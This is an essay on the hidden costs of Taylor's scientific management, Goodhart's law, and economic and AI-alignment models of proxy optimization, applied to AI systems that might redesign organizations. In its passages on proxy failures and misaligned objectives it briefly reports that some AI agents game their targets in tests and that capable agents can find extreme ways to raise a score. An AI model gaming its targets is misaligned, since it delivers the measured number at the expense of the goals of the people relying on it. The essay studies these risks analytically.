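# What the hidden costs of scientific management show about AI systems that redesign organizations for efficiency

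## Taylor's system and the question it raises for AI

Scientific management, also called Taylorism, is a system for running workplaces in which managers study each task, set the method and time for it, and pay workers for meeting the standard. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor began developing it in the early 1880s, while he was foreman of a machine shop at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia. Its influence peaked in the 1910s, but many workplaces still use standard times, written procedures and bonuses tied to output. Taylor and his followers raised production, sometimes severalfold. But some workers went on strike or withheld effort, and critics accused Taylor and his followers of stripping workers of skill and initiative. Many companies now use software to assign, time and check work, as Taylor's clerks once did, and AI systems may come to decide how whole organizations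 divide their work. The question is which of the old losses would return if AI systems redesigned organizations to raise measured efficiency.

Foremen ran the factories Taylor knew. They hired and fired workers, organized materials, directed the machines and recorded the costs, as Nelson (1995) recounts in *Industrial Engineering and the Industrial Enterprise, 1890-1940*. Engineers had already begun to criticize this arrangement as chaotic and to propose replacing it with cost accounts, production schedules and incentive wages. Taylor adopted their methods and added a timed study of the individual task, along with an explanation of why workers did so much less than they could.

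### Why workers held back

Taylor called deliberately producing less than one could "soldiering"; the modern term is output restriction. He attributed some of it to a natural liking for an easy pace. In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1911) argued that most of it came from workers' beliefs about their employers, which he thought were correct. Employers had in mind a maximum sum that each class of worker ought to earn in a day. If a worker on piece rates (pay per unit produced) passed that sum by speeding up, the employer would lower the rate. After two or three cuts, the worker limited his output to prevent another, and older workers taught newcomers to do the same. Economists call this the ratchet effect: people hold back because good performance leads to a harder standard later. Taylor had encountered it as a young machinist, when the other men threatened to throw him over the fence unless he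 slowed to half speed.

Taylor used an example to show why gentler incentive plans did not solve the problem. Under the premium plan of Henry Towne and Frederick Halsey, the employer took the quickest recorded time for a job as the standard and paid the worker perhaps a third of any wages he later saved by beating it. Suppose two men, Smart and Honest, each earn 20 cents an hour and get a new job that could take one hour. Smart spends four hours on it and Honest an hour and a half. Later both do it in one hour. Smart earns his 20 cents plus a third of the 60 cents saved, for a total of 40 cents. Honest earns 20 cents plus a third of the 10 cents saved, or about 23 cents. A standard based on past output therefore pays the most to the worker who held back most while the employer was recording times. An AI system that learned its standards from logs of past work would have the same weakness,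 at least where workers knew what the logs were for.

Taylor's remedy was for the employer to find out the quickest time independently, and then to pay well and permanently for reaching it.

### From stopwatch to instruction card

Time study means timing the elements of a job, usually with a stopwatch, to set how long the job should take. Taylor (1911), in *The Principles of Scientific Management*, described the usual routine. An observer finds ten or fifteen people who are especially good at the job, preferably in different firms, and notes the exact motions and tools each one uses. He times every motion and removes the false, slow and useless ones. He then combines the quickest remaining motions into one series, which becomes the standard method until someone finds a better one.

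The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a humble case, digging earth and wheeling it away in a barrow. Let *a*, *b*, *d* and *f* be the times to fill the barrow, start off, dump the load and drop the barrow again. Let *c* and *e* be the times to wheel it 100 feet full and 100 feet empty, *D* the distance in hundreds of feet, *L* the load in cubic feet, and *p* the time to loosen a cubic yard with a pick. A cubic yard holds 27 cubic feet, so:

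working time per cubic yard = *p* + (27 / *L*) × [*a* + *b* + *d* + *f* + *D* × (*c* + *e*)]

The observer then adds an allowance for rest and unavoidable delay, which took about 27 per cent of the time on Taylor's sample sheet. Timing elements instead of whole jobs lets the observer combine the same times in new ways for other jobs. When the barrow man moves from sand to clay, only the loading needs to be timed again. Taylor estimated that the times for fifty or sixty elements would be enough to set the time for many thousands of different shovelling jobs.

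Taylor had to choose two of the numbers rather than read them from a stopwatch: the rest allowance, which he listed among the hardest things to decide, and the severity of the task. He timed first-class men at their best, and in almost all cases he set a task that only such a man, working his hardest, could meet. But he wrote that the exact pace, between average and first-class, should depend largely on the local labour market. It should be as high as possible in Philadelphia, but perhaps lower for a shop in a small country town that needed a good deal of skilled labour. So the standard depended partly on measurement and partly on how easily the firm could replace workers.

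The results went onto an instruction card. For a lathe job, it listed the tools, where to start each cut, how deep to cut, the speed and feed, the time allowed and the pay for meeting it. A worker who finished on time and to standard earned 30 to 100 per cent above the ordinary wage. Taylor wrote one such card for overhauling boilers after doing the whole job himself. He found that much of the time was spent working in cramped positions, so he had thick pads made for the elbows, knees and hips, and put all the tools, each stamped with its own number, in one box. The cost of an overhaul fell from $62 to $11.

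Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, who worked alongside Taylor's movement and later broke with him, concentrated on workers' motions. Frank Gilbreth cut bricklaying from eighteen motions a brick to five, mainly by using an adjustable scaffold that kept bricks and mortar at the right height. Taylor reported that output on one factory wall rose from 120 bricks an hour to 350. Gilbreth had picked his men and dropped those who did not learn, so selection accounts for part of the increase. But this gain, like some others, was open only to someone who could redesign the whole job, because the men along a wall have to rise together and none of them had the authority to order a new scaffold.

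### The differential piece rate

Taylor's best-known pay scheme, the differential piece rate, set one price per piece for workers who met the daily task and a lower price for those who missed it. He first used it at Midvale in 1884, on a steel forging that machinists had been turning at four or five a day. Time study convinced him that ten were possible. Taylor gave these figures for one lathe:

| | Ordinary piece rate | Differential piece rate |
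|---|---|---|
| Pieces per day | 5 | 10 |
| Price per piece | 50 cents | 35 cents at ten a day, 25 cents below ten |
| Worker's pay per day | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| Machine cost per day | $3.37 | $3.37 |
| Total cost per piece | $1.17 | $0.69 |

A man who turned nine pieces earned $2.25, so the tenth was worth $1.25 to him. A man who turned ten had doubled his output for 40 per cent more pay. About 15 cents of the saving on each piece came from the lower price of labour, and about 34 cents from spreading the cost of the lathe over twice as many pieces. Midvale could afford to leave the rate alone because most of its saving came from using the lathe more fully, and a cut would have put the extra output at risk.

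Taylor reported that the men kept making ten pieces a day for years. Then in 1893, during a general reduction of wages, the firm by mistake replaced the differential rate with a flat 25 cents a piece, and output fell to between six and eight. Taylor called this the best possible proof of the scheme, but the flat rate also cut the pay for a ten-piece day from $3.50 to $2.50, so the drop may reflect the lower wage as much as the missing penalty. Taylor himself credited part of the original gain to better management of small details in the shop.

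### Taking knowledge and planning out of the shop

Taylor considered the pay scheme secondary. His system differed from ordinary management by giving managers four new duties. They were to replace rule of thumb with a science for each element of the work, select workers by study and then train them, and cooperate with the workers so that the work followed the science. They were also to take over the part of the work for which they were better suited, which Taylor put at about half.

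Taylor's science began with what workers already knew. He wrote that each trade had passed its methods down by word of mouth, so fifty or a hundred ways of doing each element of the work were in daily use. He called this knowledge the "principal asset or possession of every tradesman". Managers were to gather it, classify it, reduce it to rules and formulae, and give these back to the workers as instructions.

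In metal cutting, the rules went well beyond what the trade had known. The right speed and feed for a lathe depended on twelve variables, and Taylor and his colleagues experimented on them for most of 22 years. The engineer Carl Barth then designed a slide rule that let any good mechanic find the answer in under half a minute. In the shops they reorganized, Taylor's group found that manufacturers had set fewer than one machine in a hundred near its correct speed, an error a machinist could have missed even after ten years of repeating the same job.

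Taylor moved planning out of the shop along with the knowledge. "All possible brain work should be removed from the shop," he wrote, and he gave it to a planning department that laid out each worker's tasks at least a day ahead. He also split the old foreman's job among eight specialists, an arrangement he called functional foremanship, partly so that lower-paid men could run the machines. At Bethlehem Steel, by his account, about 95 per cent of the bonus workers on the roughing machines were former labourers.

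Workers complained that the system would not let them think or move without interference. Taylor answered the charge that it turned a man into an automaton by saying that surgeons also learn under minute supervision, and nobody thinks it narrows them. He added that the labourer who learns to run a lathe has gained, and that the displaced machinist can become a foreman or teacher. The point about the labourer is fair, but the comparison with surgeons is less convincing, because surgeons eventually plan operations themselves while the machinist keeps working from instruction cards. Taylor did want managers to test workers' suggestions and pay cash for the good ones. He also conceded that time study could profitably cover any work "except such operations as take place in the head of the worker", though he had seen someone time schoolboys at mathematics.

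Few firms applied Taylor's system as fully as the books described. Between 1901 and 1915 his associates worked in nearly two hundred American businesses, most of them factories. Nelson examined the surviving records and found that in a third of the factories, the consultants caused so much controversy that they never carried out time studies. Few firms adopted functional foremanship, and fewer still tried to replace the expertise of skilled workers. The improvements came overwhelmingly from removing delays and bottlenecks, better communication and incentive wages. Nelson also judges Taylor's most famous story, about a pig-iron loader he called Schmidt, to be largely apocryphal.

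Anyone comparing AI with Taylorism therefore has to choose between the system Taylor designed and the one his consultants installed. Taylor's design was expensive to carry out, since timing the yard labour at Bethlehem took two trained men two years. Software can record far more at a lower cost, so an AI system might come closer to the full design than the consultants did. Other obstacles Nelson lists, such as existing machinery and supervisors with power to lose, would remain.

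### Proxies and hidden costs

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Forgings per day, for example, is a proxy for the value of a machine shop's work. A hidden cost is a loss that a redesign causes but that the measure used to judge the redesign does not record. Taylor gave an example from the older practice of letting a contractor run part of a factory. The contractor cared mainly about output, and the company's machine tools wore out fast. Taylor's own table for the Midvale lathe also has gaps, since it covers wages and machine cost but not the time-study staff or the strain on men working, in his words, "at their maximum pace from morning to night".

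Four costs matter most for the comparison with AI. The first is deskilling, which means changing a job so that it needs less skill, or losing a skill through lack of use. It looks like a saving on a cost sheet because less skilled workers are paid less. The loss appears only when conditions change and nobody on the shop floor can adapt.

Resistance includes strikes and quitting as well as output restriction. Unlike a strike, output restriction does not show up in production records. Taylor warned that managers could use time study as a club, and described a firm with between three and four thousand employees where they did. Managers drove the men harder without much more pay, which led to a series of strikes and worse conditions than before. Nelson concludes that workers were in many cases right to fear rate cuts.

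Metric gaming is raising a measured number by means that do not serve the goal behind it. It is the behaviour behind Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Taylor saw the danger and put inspection in place before he asked for speed. At a bicycle-ball factory in Massachusetts, where about 120 women picked out defective steel balls, four trusted inspectors rechecked lots without knowing whose work they were checking. Every two or three days the foreman slipped in a lot with a known number of bad balls to test the inspectors. The firm pushed for output only after these checks were in place, and it introduced a piece rate that paid extra for accuracy. In the end 35 women did the work of 120, in a shorter day and for much higher pay. Taylor reported that the old system had let through 58 per cent more defective balls than the new one.

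Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their work but have not written down and may be unable to state. A firm loses it when experienced people leave or stop doing the work before anyone has recorded what they know. Recording it is harder than it looks. Taylor and an assistant had to throw away months of time observations, mostly because they had left out some detail that seemed unimportant.

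### What AI-led redesign could mean

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines algorithmic management as the use of software, with or without AI, to do fully or partly the tasks that human managers traditionally did, including assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* reports that such software is already widely used in most of the six countries surveyed. AI-led redesign goes further, changing an organization's jobs, targets or structure based on an AI system's decisions or recommendations. For example, algorithmic management software might fill shifts on a rota designed by people, whereas in AI-led redesign a system might decide which jobs should exist.

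It could happen in three ways, and the history does not bear equally on all of them.

In one arrangement, AI advises managers. The system does the kind of analysis that Taylor's planning department did, but managers still decide whether to act on it and can consider factors the analysis doesn't measure.

In another case, AI manages people by setting their tasks, watching their progress and judging the results. This is close to Taylor's proposal that the planning department run the works, so that in theory the managers could all be away for a month. The ratchet effect should carry over directly, since the workers are still human and still have reason to fear a harder standard.

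In the remaining case, AI agents replace the workers, so nobody is left to hold back output for fear of a rate cut. The former workers' skill and tacit knowledge may be lost entirely. Whether gaming continues depends on how the agents treat their targets.

Showing that one of these costs would return requires evidence from the older cases of what caused the loss and under what conditions, and evidence that those conditions also hold in the AI case. A resemblance between a stopwatch and a dashboard is not enough. Deskilling is evident when people do worse without the system than they did before it was introduced, and resistance when workers who expect a harder standard produce less than similar workers who do not. Gaming is evident when the targeted number rises but an independent measure of the goal does not. The sign of lost tacit knowledge is that work deteriorates after experienced people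 leave, even though their successors follow the written procedure.

The reverse of these findings would be evidence that the hidden costs will not recur with AI systems. So would proof that a loss depended on something an AI system changes, such as a manager's ignorance of how long a job takes. A large rise in output is weak evidence either way, because output can rise even when a redesign has hidden costs. A single strike or spoiled batch also does not show that a redesign did more harm than good. Showing that requires a measure the redesign was not meant to improve, and some estimate of what would have happened without the redesign.

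## Formal models of what happens when a measure becomes the goal

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that he meant regularities that are real, not due to chance, but that depend heavily on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. The original case was money. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports a comparison of several measures of the money supply across developed countries. In each country, the measure that policymakers targeted had a different relationship with the economy from the measures they didn't target.

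The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) held that as people rely more heavily on a social statistic to make decisions, they come under more pressure to falsify it, and its use is more likely to "distort and corrupt" the activity it was supposed to track. Campbell went further than Goodhart by claiming that the work behind a number gets worse, in addition to the number becoming uninformative.

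Neither law explains how the damage happens or how much pressure it takes. Economists and AI researchers have since built models that explain both, but these models rely on assumptions that may not hold in a real workplace.

### Paying for one task out of two

Most jobs include several tasks, and some are easier to count than others. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) describe a production worker who makes parts and also looks after the machine. A piece rate may make him work harder, but it also gives him a reason to shift his attention from the machine to the parts.

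Suppose he has eight hours and spends *a* of them on output, which the firm counts, and *b* on upkeep, which it does not. The output is worth 4√*a* and the upkeep 4√*b*. The square roots mean that the first hour on either task is worth more than the eighth.

| Hours on output | Hours on upkeep | Counted output | Uncounted upkeep | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 9.8 | 5.7 | 15.5 |
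| 7 | 1 | 10.6 | 4.0 | 14.6 |
| 8 | 0 | 11.3 | 0 | 11.3 |

On a flat wage, the worker has no reason to refuse to split his time evenly between output and upkeep. If the firm pays only for the output count, every hour he moves from upkeep to output raises his pay, so he spends all eight hours on output. The count rises 41 per cent and the total value falls 29 per cent, but the firm's records show only the rise.

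Most of the loss comes from the last hour. Moving two hours from upkeep to output raises the count by 22 per cent and lowers the total by about 3 per cent. A worker who took some pride in the machine might stop there, and the firm would hardly notice the loss.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's general model has a worker who chooses how much effort to put into each task, at some private cost, and an employer who sees only noisy signals of that effort. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate *α* for each unit of measured performance. When there are two tasks and only the first can be measured, the best rate is:

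*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂) / (1 + *r* × *σ*² × [*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂² / *C*₂₂])

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ show how fast each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and *C*₁₂ shows how much more burdensome one task becomes when the worker does more of the other. *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, and *σ*² is the noise in the measure. The denominator reflects what economists already knew, that pay should depend less on a measure when the measure is noisy or the worker is cautious. The numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it would displace. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the best rate can be zero even when the measure is perfectly accurate.

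The subtraction becomes an addition when *C*₁₂ is negative, which means that doing one task makes the other easier. If keeping the machine clean made it less tiring to run, the firm should pay more for output than it would otherwise. So strong pay for a measured task is harmful only where the tasks compete for the worker's attention.

In home renovation, speed and care compete fully for the contractor's time. A homeowner could pay a bonus for finishing on time, but also wants care and good advice, which are hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless if done with no care and that the contractor can move time freely between the two. Any bonus for speed then takes all the time away from care, so a flat fee is the best contract, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. The proof also assumes that people will do some work without a bonus because they don't dislike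 all of it, since a contractor who worked only for a bonus would do nothing for a flat fee.

The model also explains why employees usually have weaker incentives than people who own their equipment. An owner who wears out a machine pays for it himself, so strong rewards for output are less dangerous. Taylor's complaint about inside contractors fits this well, since they profited from output while running the company's tools. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where a franchisee keeps at least 90 per cent of each extra dollar of sales, while the manager of an almost identical company-owned restaurant typically has no explicit bonus.

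One remedy is to measure the neglected task, as Taylor did when he assigned inspectors to check the work of the steel-ball inspectors. Another is to divide the jobs differently, so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and someone else does the rest for a flat wage. An AI system that designs jobs could divide them this way across a whole firm, but only if it had some record that the unmeasured tasks existed.

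### When a good week brings a pay cut

The multitask model covers a single period, but the ratchet effect, which Taylor described from his own time as a machinist, depends on later periods too. Weitzman (1979), in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, modelled it for enterprises in planned economies, where planners used current performance to help set future targets. The enterprise has to weigh the reward for doing well now against the harder targets that follow.

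A worker who is paid $1 a unit and can make 12 units a week earns $12 in his first week at full output. If the employer then cuts the rate so that 12 units earn $8, and he keeps making 12 a week, he earns $84 for 120 units over ten weeks. If he had held himself to 9 units a week and the employer had left the rate alone, he would have earned $90 for 90 units, which is $6 more for a quarter less work.

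The worker's better plan depends on how long he expects to stay. Going all out earns him an extra $3 in the first week but costs him $1 in every later week, so the two plans tie at four weeks. He earns more by holding back only if he stays longer than that. If software reset the rate every day instead of every week, the plans would tie at four days. Frequent updating, an apparent strength of algorithmic management, would therefore give almost everyone a reason to hold back.

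The employer loses from this too. If each unit is worth more than a dollar to the firm, it would do better to pay $120 for 120 units than $90 for 90. But the worker will make 120 only if he believes the rate will stay the same, and an employer who has just learned that the worker can make 12 is tempted to cut it.

*When Piece Rates Work*, a study of the Lancashire cotton-spinning industry, describes firms that did not cut piece rates and workers who did not hold back output. The two sides negotiated lists of standard rates, which community standards then enforced. Competition for labour can have a similar effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which ratchet effects were substantial without labour-market competition and nearly disappeared with it, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers.

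Charness and colleagues' model also assumes that the worker knows something the firm does not. This is the assumption AI is most likely to undermine, if the software can work out how fast a job can be done without relying on logs of past output.

### Four ways a proxy and its goal come apart

Multitasking and ratchets both involve a worker responding to pay, but a proxy can also fail when nobody is trying to get around it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a proxy can fail, though they acknowledge that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed.

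Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure equals the goal plus random error, because picking the highest scores also favours errors that happen to raise the score. Suppose a firm promotes the people with the best sales last month, and that skill and luck vary equally. A salesperson who sold 20 per cent more than average will, on average, be only 10 per cent better than average. Only an exact measure avoids this completely. The problem also grows with the number of options compared, so if an AI system picks the best of ten thousand possible rotas using noisy data, the winner's score will overstate its merit by more than if the system had picked from ten.

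In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not far outside it. This may happen because the model was too simple to begin with, or because things really do work differently at the extreme. Intel's engineers ran into a similar problem in the late 1990s, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *What AI Can Teach Us About Designing Better KPIs*. The company had long used clock speed as its main measure of a processor. As it pushed the speed higher, the chips overheated and drew too much power, and gains in real computing performance shrank.

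Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure without changing whatever made it a good sign. Suppose a call centre finds that its best agents finish their calls quickly because they know the products well. A manager who sets the phone system to end every call after five minutes will get short calls, but the agents will know no more about the products than before. The manager may have been right about the original correlation, but it held only while nobody was controlling the length of the calls.

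The fourth mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, involves another party with goals of its own. Wells Fargo pressed its employees to sell eight financial products to each customer. By 2016 the public had learned that employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in this category, along with the story of colonial officials in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras and found that people were breeding them.

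Replacing workers with AI agents would therefore remove less of the problem than it seems to. Problems from noise, extreme values and mistaken causes can arise whenever a person or an AI agent optimizes a proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant expect all of these effects to grow as the optimizer becomes more powerful. The adversarial kind would disappear only if the agents had no aims that conflicted with the firm's, and some AI agents already game their targets in tests.

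### What happens to things the target leaves out

Suppose the measure is perfectly accurate but incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an AI system whose objective covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better, other things equal, but requires more of a limited supply of resources. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The system keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as possible.

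Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. To prove this, suppose the process had settled with some omitted attribute still above its floor. The system could then lower that attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in its objective. Its score would rise, so the process had not settled. In the workshop example, upkeep is the omitted attribute, and it falls to its floor of zero hours.

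This result requires that the attributes left out of the objective compete for the same resources as those included, that the system can affect them, and that it keeps optimizing to the end. It can happen without malice and without any mistake about the attributes that are included.

Driving an omitted attribute to its floor may not be disastrous if the floor is high. The second theorem gives the condition under which it is. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or very bad. Then, for any level of value, optimizing an incomplete objective will eventually bring the total below that level if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns can produce this condition.

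One example of the model is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two in the objective. The total value rises at first and then falls. The same happens if they put any other pair of the four in the objective.

Two changes to the model avoid the loss. The first requires the system to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. The second lets people revise the objective as they go, always including the attributes that matter most at that point. This works if the system does not waste resources and does not change the world too quickly for people to react. A firm that reviews its targets quarterly would have trouble reacting in time if an AI system reorganized the work every week.

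Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the argument to extremely capable AI that maximizes a fixed objective defined on outcomes. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, because doing great harm takes skill. In one of their examples, an AI agent that maintains an electricity grid's software would struggle to get any change accepted if it acted at random. A highly competent agent could find extreme ways to raise its score, and specifying an objective that rules these out would take an impractical amount of information. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. If something similar holds for organizations, the obstacles that stopped Taylor's consultants from installing his whole system may have prevented some of the harm along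 with some of the gain.

### When maximizing a proxy still helps

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows only what would happen if the floors were low enough, which they may not be. He also thinks the theorem's condition is too demanding, because it excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can do harm in those cases too.

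Neth proposes two replacements. The weaker one, which he calls Minimal Balance, holds when at least one omitted feature is above its floor in the best possible state. Maximizing the proxy then cannot lead to that state, though it might still improve on the present one. The stronger one, Actual Balance, holds when some omitted feature is above its floor today and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy will then eventually make things worse than leaving them alone.

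His own example has two goods, *x* and *y*, with a total value of *x* + *y* and the constraint 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Maximizing *x* alone drives *y* to zero and gives a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who began with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a small gain for someone who began with 2 of each, for a total of 4.

The same comparison applies to the workshop, and it helps explain how Taylor's methods could neglect something important and still benefit the firm. Suppose the worker had been idle for half the day and had split the other four hours evenly between output and upkeep. His total would have been 11.3, the same as when he spends all eight hours on output. If he had been idle for more than half the day, paying for the count alone would raise the total despite the neglected machine, though the total would still fall short of the possible 16. Hidden costs are therefore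 most worrying in organizations that already work fairly well, because they have more to lose.

Neth also compares the loss from using a proxy with the resources needed to find out what really matters. In the workshop, the best total is 4.7 units a day higher than the total from maximizing the count, so the firm should be willing to give up as much as 4.7 units a day to measure upkeep properly.

An easier approach is to pursue the proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. Neth considers this plausible, but it depends on noticing when things get worse, which can be difficult because the effects may come late or have another cause. A neglected machine, for example, can run for months before it breaks down. He stresses that his results apply only in the long run and, without further assumptions, do not show how soon a proxy will become harmful.

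### The job description and the vase

All these models assume that the objective leaves something out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that such omissions are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that employment contracts are incomplete. People drafting a contract cannot foresee every situation, and writing terms for all the ones they do foresee would cost too much. Some things that matter are impossible to describe or verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more. The designers of an AI system's objective face a version of each problem. For instance, terms that a court cannot verify correspond to behavior that nobody yet knows how to train into a system.

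They also apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI systems. It is easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but hard to reward it for letting other drivers in. Designers may therefore do better to reward speed less than they could, or to leave some easily measured result out of the objective. They also suggest rewarding a system for wider results as well as for its own task. An AI system that labels photographs on a social network, for example, might also gain or lose reward according to advertising revenue, staff retention and bad publicity.

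The comparison breaks down because law and custom fill gaps in a worker's contract but not in a robot's objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine hiring someone to carry boxes across a room for a fixed sum per box. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks round it, even though nobody mentioned vases, because she knows she might have to pay for breaking it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over, because its objective includes no penalty for doing so.

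Taylor's workers brought this kind of understanding to the job, so his instruction cards could be incomplete without ruining the work. AI systems would vary in how much of it they bring. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing about agents that learn from a reward function, whereas models that have learned from large amounts of human writing can usually work out that people want their vases left standing. Experiments are needed to determine whether they act on that when a target rewards the opposite. Even a well-meaning system would need to know that there was a vase, and much of what keeps a workplace running never appears in its records.

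### What the models leave open

The 29 per cent loss in the workshop came from the square roots. Suppose instead that each hour on either task were worth 2 units, regardless of how many came before it. An even split would still give 16. Spending all eight hours on output would double the count and also give 16, so neglecting upkeep would lose nothing. If a machine with no upkeep made nothing usable, neglecting upkeep would lose everything. The worker, pay scheme and uncounted task are the same in all three versions, so a firm would have to find out how much upkeep contributes before it could know which version applied.

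Whether the other assumptions hold is also an empirical question. The theorem on omitted attributes assumes a fixed target, but firms revise theirs. Managers may overrule a system before it reaches the extreme. Workers may look after a machine even if nobody pays them to, or they may quit.

The ratchet model makes a clear prediction about output, but it is hard to test. *Output restriction and the ratchet effect* (2018) notes that there are plenty of anecdotes about workers holding back, but that this is hard to identify in practice. A researcher has to know how much someone could have produced as well as how much they did. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, shows that the tests in earlier statistical studies of managers could detect a ratchet effect where there was none.

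## The archives on Bethlehem Steel, Watertown Arsenal and the Hoxie inquiry

Taylor was sure he could work out how much people could produce, and the example he used most came from the Bethlehem Steel Company in Pennsylvania. The job was loading pig iron, which is crude iron cast in bars ("pigs") of about 92 pounds each. Taylor wrote that the company had 80,000 tons of it lying in a field, and sold it when the Spanish-American War pushed up the price in 1898. Each labourer picked up a pig, walked up a plank and dropped it into a railway car. The men, in a gang of about 75, were each loading 12½ long tons a day (a long ton is 2,240 pounds). Taylor concluded that a first-class man should load 47 or 48.

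Taylor said he watched the gang for three or four days, chose four likely men, looked into their habits and began with one he called Schmidt, who trotted home after work and was building himself a house. Schmidt earned $1.15 a day. Taylor offered him $1.85 to lift, walk and sit down when a man with a watch told him to. By half past five Schmidt had loaded 47½ tons, and Taylor wrote that he practically never fell short in the next three years. Other men joined him until all the iron was loaded at that pace, though only about one in eight of the original gang was strong enough to keep it up.

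On these figures, the labour cost of a ton fell from 9.2 cents ($1.15 ÷ 12.5) to 3.9 cents ($1.85 ÷ 47.5). Output rose to 3.8 times its old level, and pay rose 61 per cent. At the old rate, 47.5 tons would have cost $4.37 in wages, so the company saved $2.52 a day on each man like Schmidt, before paying for planning and supervision.

Pig iron handling became national news in November 1910, when the lawyer Louis Brandeis argued at a hearing on railway freight rates that the railways could raise wages and cut costs by adopting Taylor's methods. Drury's *Scientific Management* (1915) recounts that Brandeis and a few of Taylor's associates had chosen the name "scientific management" only the month before. His witnesses testified that the system had at least doubled or tripled output per worker in handling pig iron, shovelling coal, laying bricks and making machinery. The commission hearing the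 case wrote two short paragraphs on the system, calling it experimental, but magazines wrote about it throughout 1911.

### How Bethlehem arrived at its figure

In 1963 the management historian Charles Wrege set out to learn what had become of Schmidt. He and Amedeo Perroni identified Schmidt as Henry Noll. They also found a report in Taylor's papers, dated 17 June 1899, by James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle, who had run the pig-iron trial. They published the results in 1974 as *Taylor's Pig Tale*. *テイラーの「銑鉄運搬作業実験」について* (Harada 原田, 1977) summarizes it in detail.

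On 10 March 1899 Taylor and the company's vice-president told Gillespie and Wolle to observe the loading so that the company could set a piece rate. In the first eighteen days of that month, according to official figures, the men each loaded 12.8 tons a day at 9 cents a ton, so Taylor's account of the starting rate was right. On 13 March Gillespie and Wolle took the ten best loaders from one gang and told them to work as fast as they could. The ten loaded 16 tons in 14 minutes and were exhausted. Gillespie and Wolle estimated from watching individual men that a first-class man at top speed could load 7½ tons an hour, or 75 tons in a ten-hour day. They took off 40 per cent for rest and unavoidable delay, which left 45 tons a day.

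Gillespie and Wolle could not have learned from a 14-minute trial how much rest a man needs in ten hours, and Literary Hub's *How Middle Management Made the Modern World* calls the 40 per cent allowance arbitrary. The task depended heavily on it. If they had used the 27 per cent that Taylor allowed on his sample sheet for barrow work, the same 75 tons would have given a task of about 55 tons. With 50 per cent, it would have been 37½. The 75 tons was also doubtful. Harada points out that 16 tons in 14 minutes comes to 68.6 tons a man over ten hours, and 40 per cent off that leaves 41. Faster or more precise timing, whether by software or by a person, would not have helped them choose the allowance.

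Their records do show how output rose:

| Date in 1899 | Who was loading, and how | Long tons per man per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1–18 March | The usual gangs, on day wages | 12.8 |
| 11 March | Twelve men picked at random, under observation | 23.8 |
| 30 March | Five volunteers on piece rates, sharing a car | about 32 |
| 31 March | Three of the volunteers, one to a car | 33.5, 38 and 45.75 |
| 1–15 June | Three piece-rate men, averages | 45.9, 49.9 and 55.1 |

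Twelve ordinary labourers nearly doubled the usual output before anyone had set a piece rate or selected men for strength. This supports Taylor's belief that gangs held back, although one day under observation does not show what they could have kept up. When Taylor asked other managers how far ordinary incentives could raise output from the usual 12½ tons, their highest estimates were 18 to 25 tons, about what the twelve men achieved.

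The later gains are harder to explain, because several things changed at once. Gillespie and Wolle designed a fitting that hooked the plank quickly to the side of the car. They stopped crowding eight to twelve men round one car, where they had got in each other's way. They also introduced the piece rate, and the men who disliked it left.

### The men who refused

Taylor set the rate at 3¾ cents a ton. At that rate, a man who loaded the usual 12.8 tons would have earned 48 cents, and he would have had to load nearly 31 tons to match his old pay of $1.15.

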